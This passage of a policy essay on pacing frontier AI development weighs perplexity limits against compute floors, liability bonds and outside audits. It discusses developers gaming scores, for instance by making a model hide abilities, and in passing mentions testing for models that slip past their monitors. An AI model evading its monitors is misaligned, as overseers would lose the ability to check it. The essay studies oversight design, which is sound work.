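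A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A perplexity limit set at GPT-4's level would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between those two models, though it would have caught the rapid improvement since GPT-5.3.

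A limit could also change how developers train. Kaplan warns that they might pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods and then advance quickly as soon as the limit rose.

Developers could easily game a perplexity limit because they would want a bad score. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never writes the letter Z. It gives any token containing Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would spot this trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and data, or retrain the model to recover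 abilities that the developer had hidden. Some cases would still be unclear, such as when a developer changed its training for good reasons and got a worse score as a side effect.

Companies' scores are not directly comparable either, because the companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of 1/16. One treats the word as a single token and has a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens, gives each a probability of 1/4, and has a perplexity of 4, although it predicted the word no better. According to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. A regulator could fix this by measuring loss per word on a shared set of texts. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could produce such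 a set fairly easily.

They would still welcome a perplexity limit, because it would slow development somewhat and developers could improve the standard over time, but they prefer other ways of slowing down. Kaplan would replace the single limit with a combination of a capability score taken after all training, tests for models slipping past their monitors, and an estimate of how much AI itself contributes to the pace of AI research. This combination would measure the danger better, but it would also be risk-based, so it would need a backstop of its own.

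One of Kaplan's criticisms is that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but not an upper one. That is a problem for a limit meant to keep models below a certain level, but a backstop only sets a minimum requirement, so a lower bound could be enough. Loss is still easier to game than compute, because a developer can make a model predict text badly much more easily than it can hide 100,000 chips. Compute is therefore the better backstop, despite its looser link with capability.

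### A floor under the scores

Compute could put a floor under Mehta's risk score, which multiplies compute $C$ by autonomy $A$ and reach $R$. The rule below is an illustration, and nobody has proposed it:

$$\text{risk figure} = \text{the larger of } C \times A \times R \;\text{ and }\; 10\% \times C$$

On Mehta's best estimates, Model X scores 3.15 × 10²⁵. This is above the floor of 3 × 10²⁵ (10% of 3 × 10²⁶), so the floor has no effect. If the developer argues the model's autonomy down from 0.70 to 0.40 and its reach from 0.15 to 0.05, the score falls by 81%, to 6 × 10²⁴. But the floor keeps the risk figure at 3 × 10²⁵, only 5% below the original score. As in Blum's argument for the leverage ratio, a developer is less tempted to make a false report when it gains so little by doing so.

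A floor disadvantages developers that really do make a model safer. Suppose another developer trains a model with the same compute and autonomy but seals it off so well that its true reach is 0.01. The table shows both models' risk figures under different floors, in units of 10²⁵ operations.

| Floor | Model X, original scores | Model X, lowered scores | Sealed-off model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.15 | 0.6 | 0.21 |
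| 3% of compute | 3.15 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10% of compute | 3.15 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 17% of compute | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |

With a 10% floor, the sealed-off model gets the same figure as a more widely connected Model X with lowered scores, and more than 14 times what its risk warrants. At an autonomy of 0.70, cutting reach below about 0.14 doesn't lower the figure any further, so the developer has no incentive to withhold tools and users up to that level. The leverage ratio has the same side effect on banks.

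A 3% floor would leave developers with more reason to isolate a model, but also more reason to understate its scores. Regulators could instead grant a discount for isolation that an outsider has inspected. This would work better for a model on disconnected machines than for one restricted by software permissions, which a developer can change in minutes.

The floor would also work badly with Mehta's tiers. His strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so a 10% floor would not keep Model X in it. A 17% floor would, but it would override even Mehta's best estimates, so autonomy and reach would no longer affect the result. The floor would work better with a requirement that rises steadily with the risk figure.

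Better algorithms would weaken the floor over time. If training became three times as efficient, a model as capable as Model X would need only 10²⁶ operations and its floor would fall to 10²⁵. The regulator would have to raise the floor to 30% of compute to keep the same minimum. The European Commission can already change the AI Act's threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and a floor would need similar updates.

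### What the figure could determine

The most direct use would be to set the size of a liability bond. If a regulator required $1 billion per 10²⁵ operations in the risk figure, Model X would need a bond of $3.15 billion. Lowering the model's scores would save the developer $2.55 billion without the floor and $150 million with it. The same scale could set the minimum insurance cover, in place of the flat $2 billion in Trout's proposal. Either way, the regulator would have to add up the figures for all of a developer's models, because otherwise the developer could avoid a large bond by training several smaller models.

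A floor doesn't fix a requirement that is too small, however. A $3 billion bond would barely change the behaviour of a company that can raise $100 billion, for the same reasons as a $6 billion one. Tying the risk figure to a safety share might do more, with the regulator raising the required percentage for more dangerous models. The floor would then stop a developer from reducing its safety work just by giving its models better scores.

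### Who could check it?

Frontier developers have begun to accept outside auditors. In early December 2026, the six companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to dates for carrying it out. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
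| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies will also hire their own auditors, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. None of the five commitments requires an auditor to count compute, but auditors with access to the companies' records could.

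A count of the operations in a training run would be easier to check than most of what outside reviewers now examine. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers extensive access and let them publish their main conclusions, but removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A count leaves less room for interpretation, once the rules specify which runs to include.

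Secrecy would still be a difficulty because developers usually hide their training compute from rivals, and McCandlish acknowledged that revealing Anthropic's would hurt the company competitively. An auditor could give the exact figure to a regulator in confidence, but if the regulator then published the size of the bond, rivals could calculate the compute from it whenever the floor applied. Publishing a range for the bond instead of its exact size would reveal less.

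A regulator could also compare the developer's figure with records that the developer doesn't control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft know how much compute they rent to Anthropic, so the regulator could use their bills to check whether Anthropic's total was implausibly low. Google designs its own chips and runs them in its own data centres, so there are no rental bills to check. Inspectors would have to count the machines, and could check their count against deliveries from Google's chip manufacturers and its data centres' electricity use.
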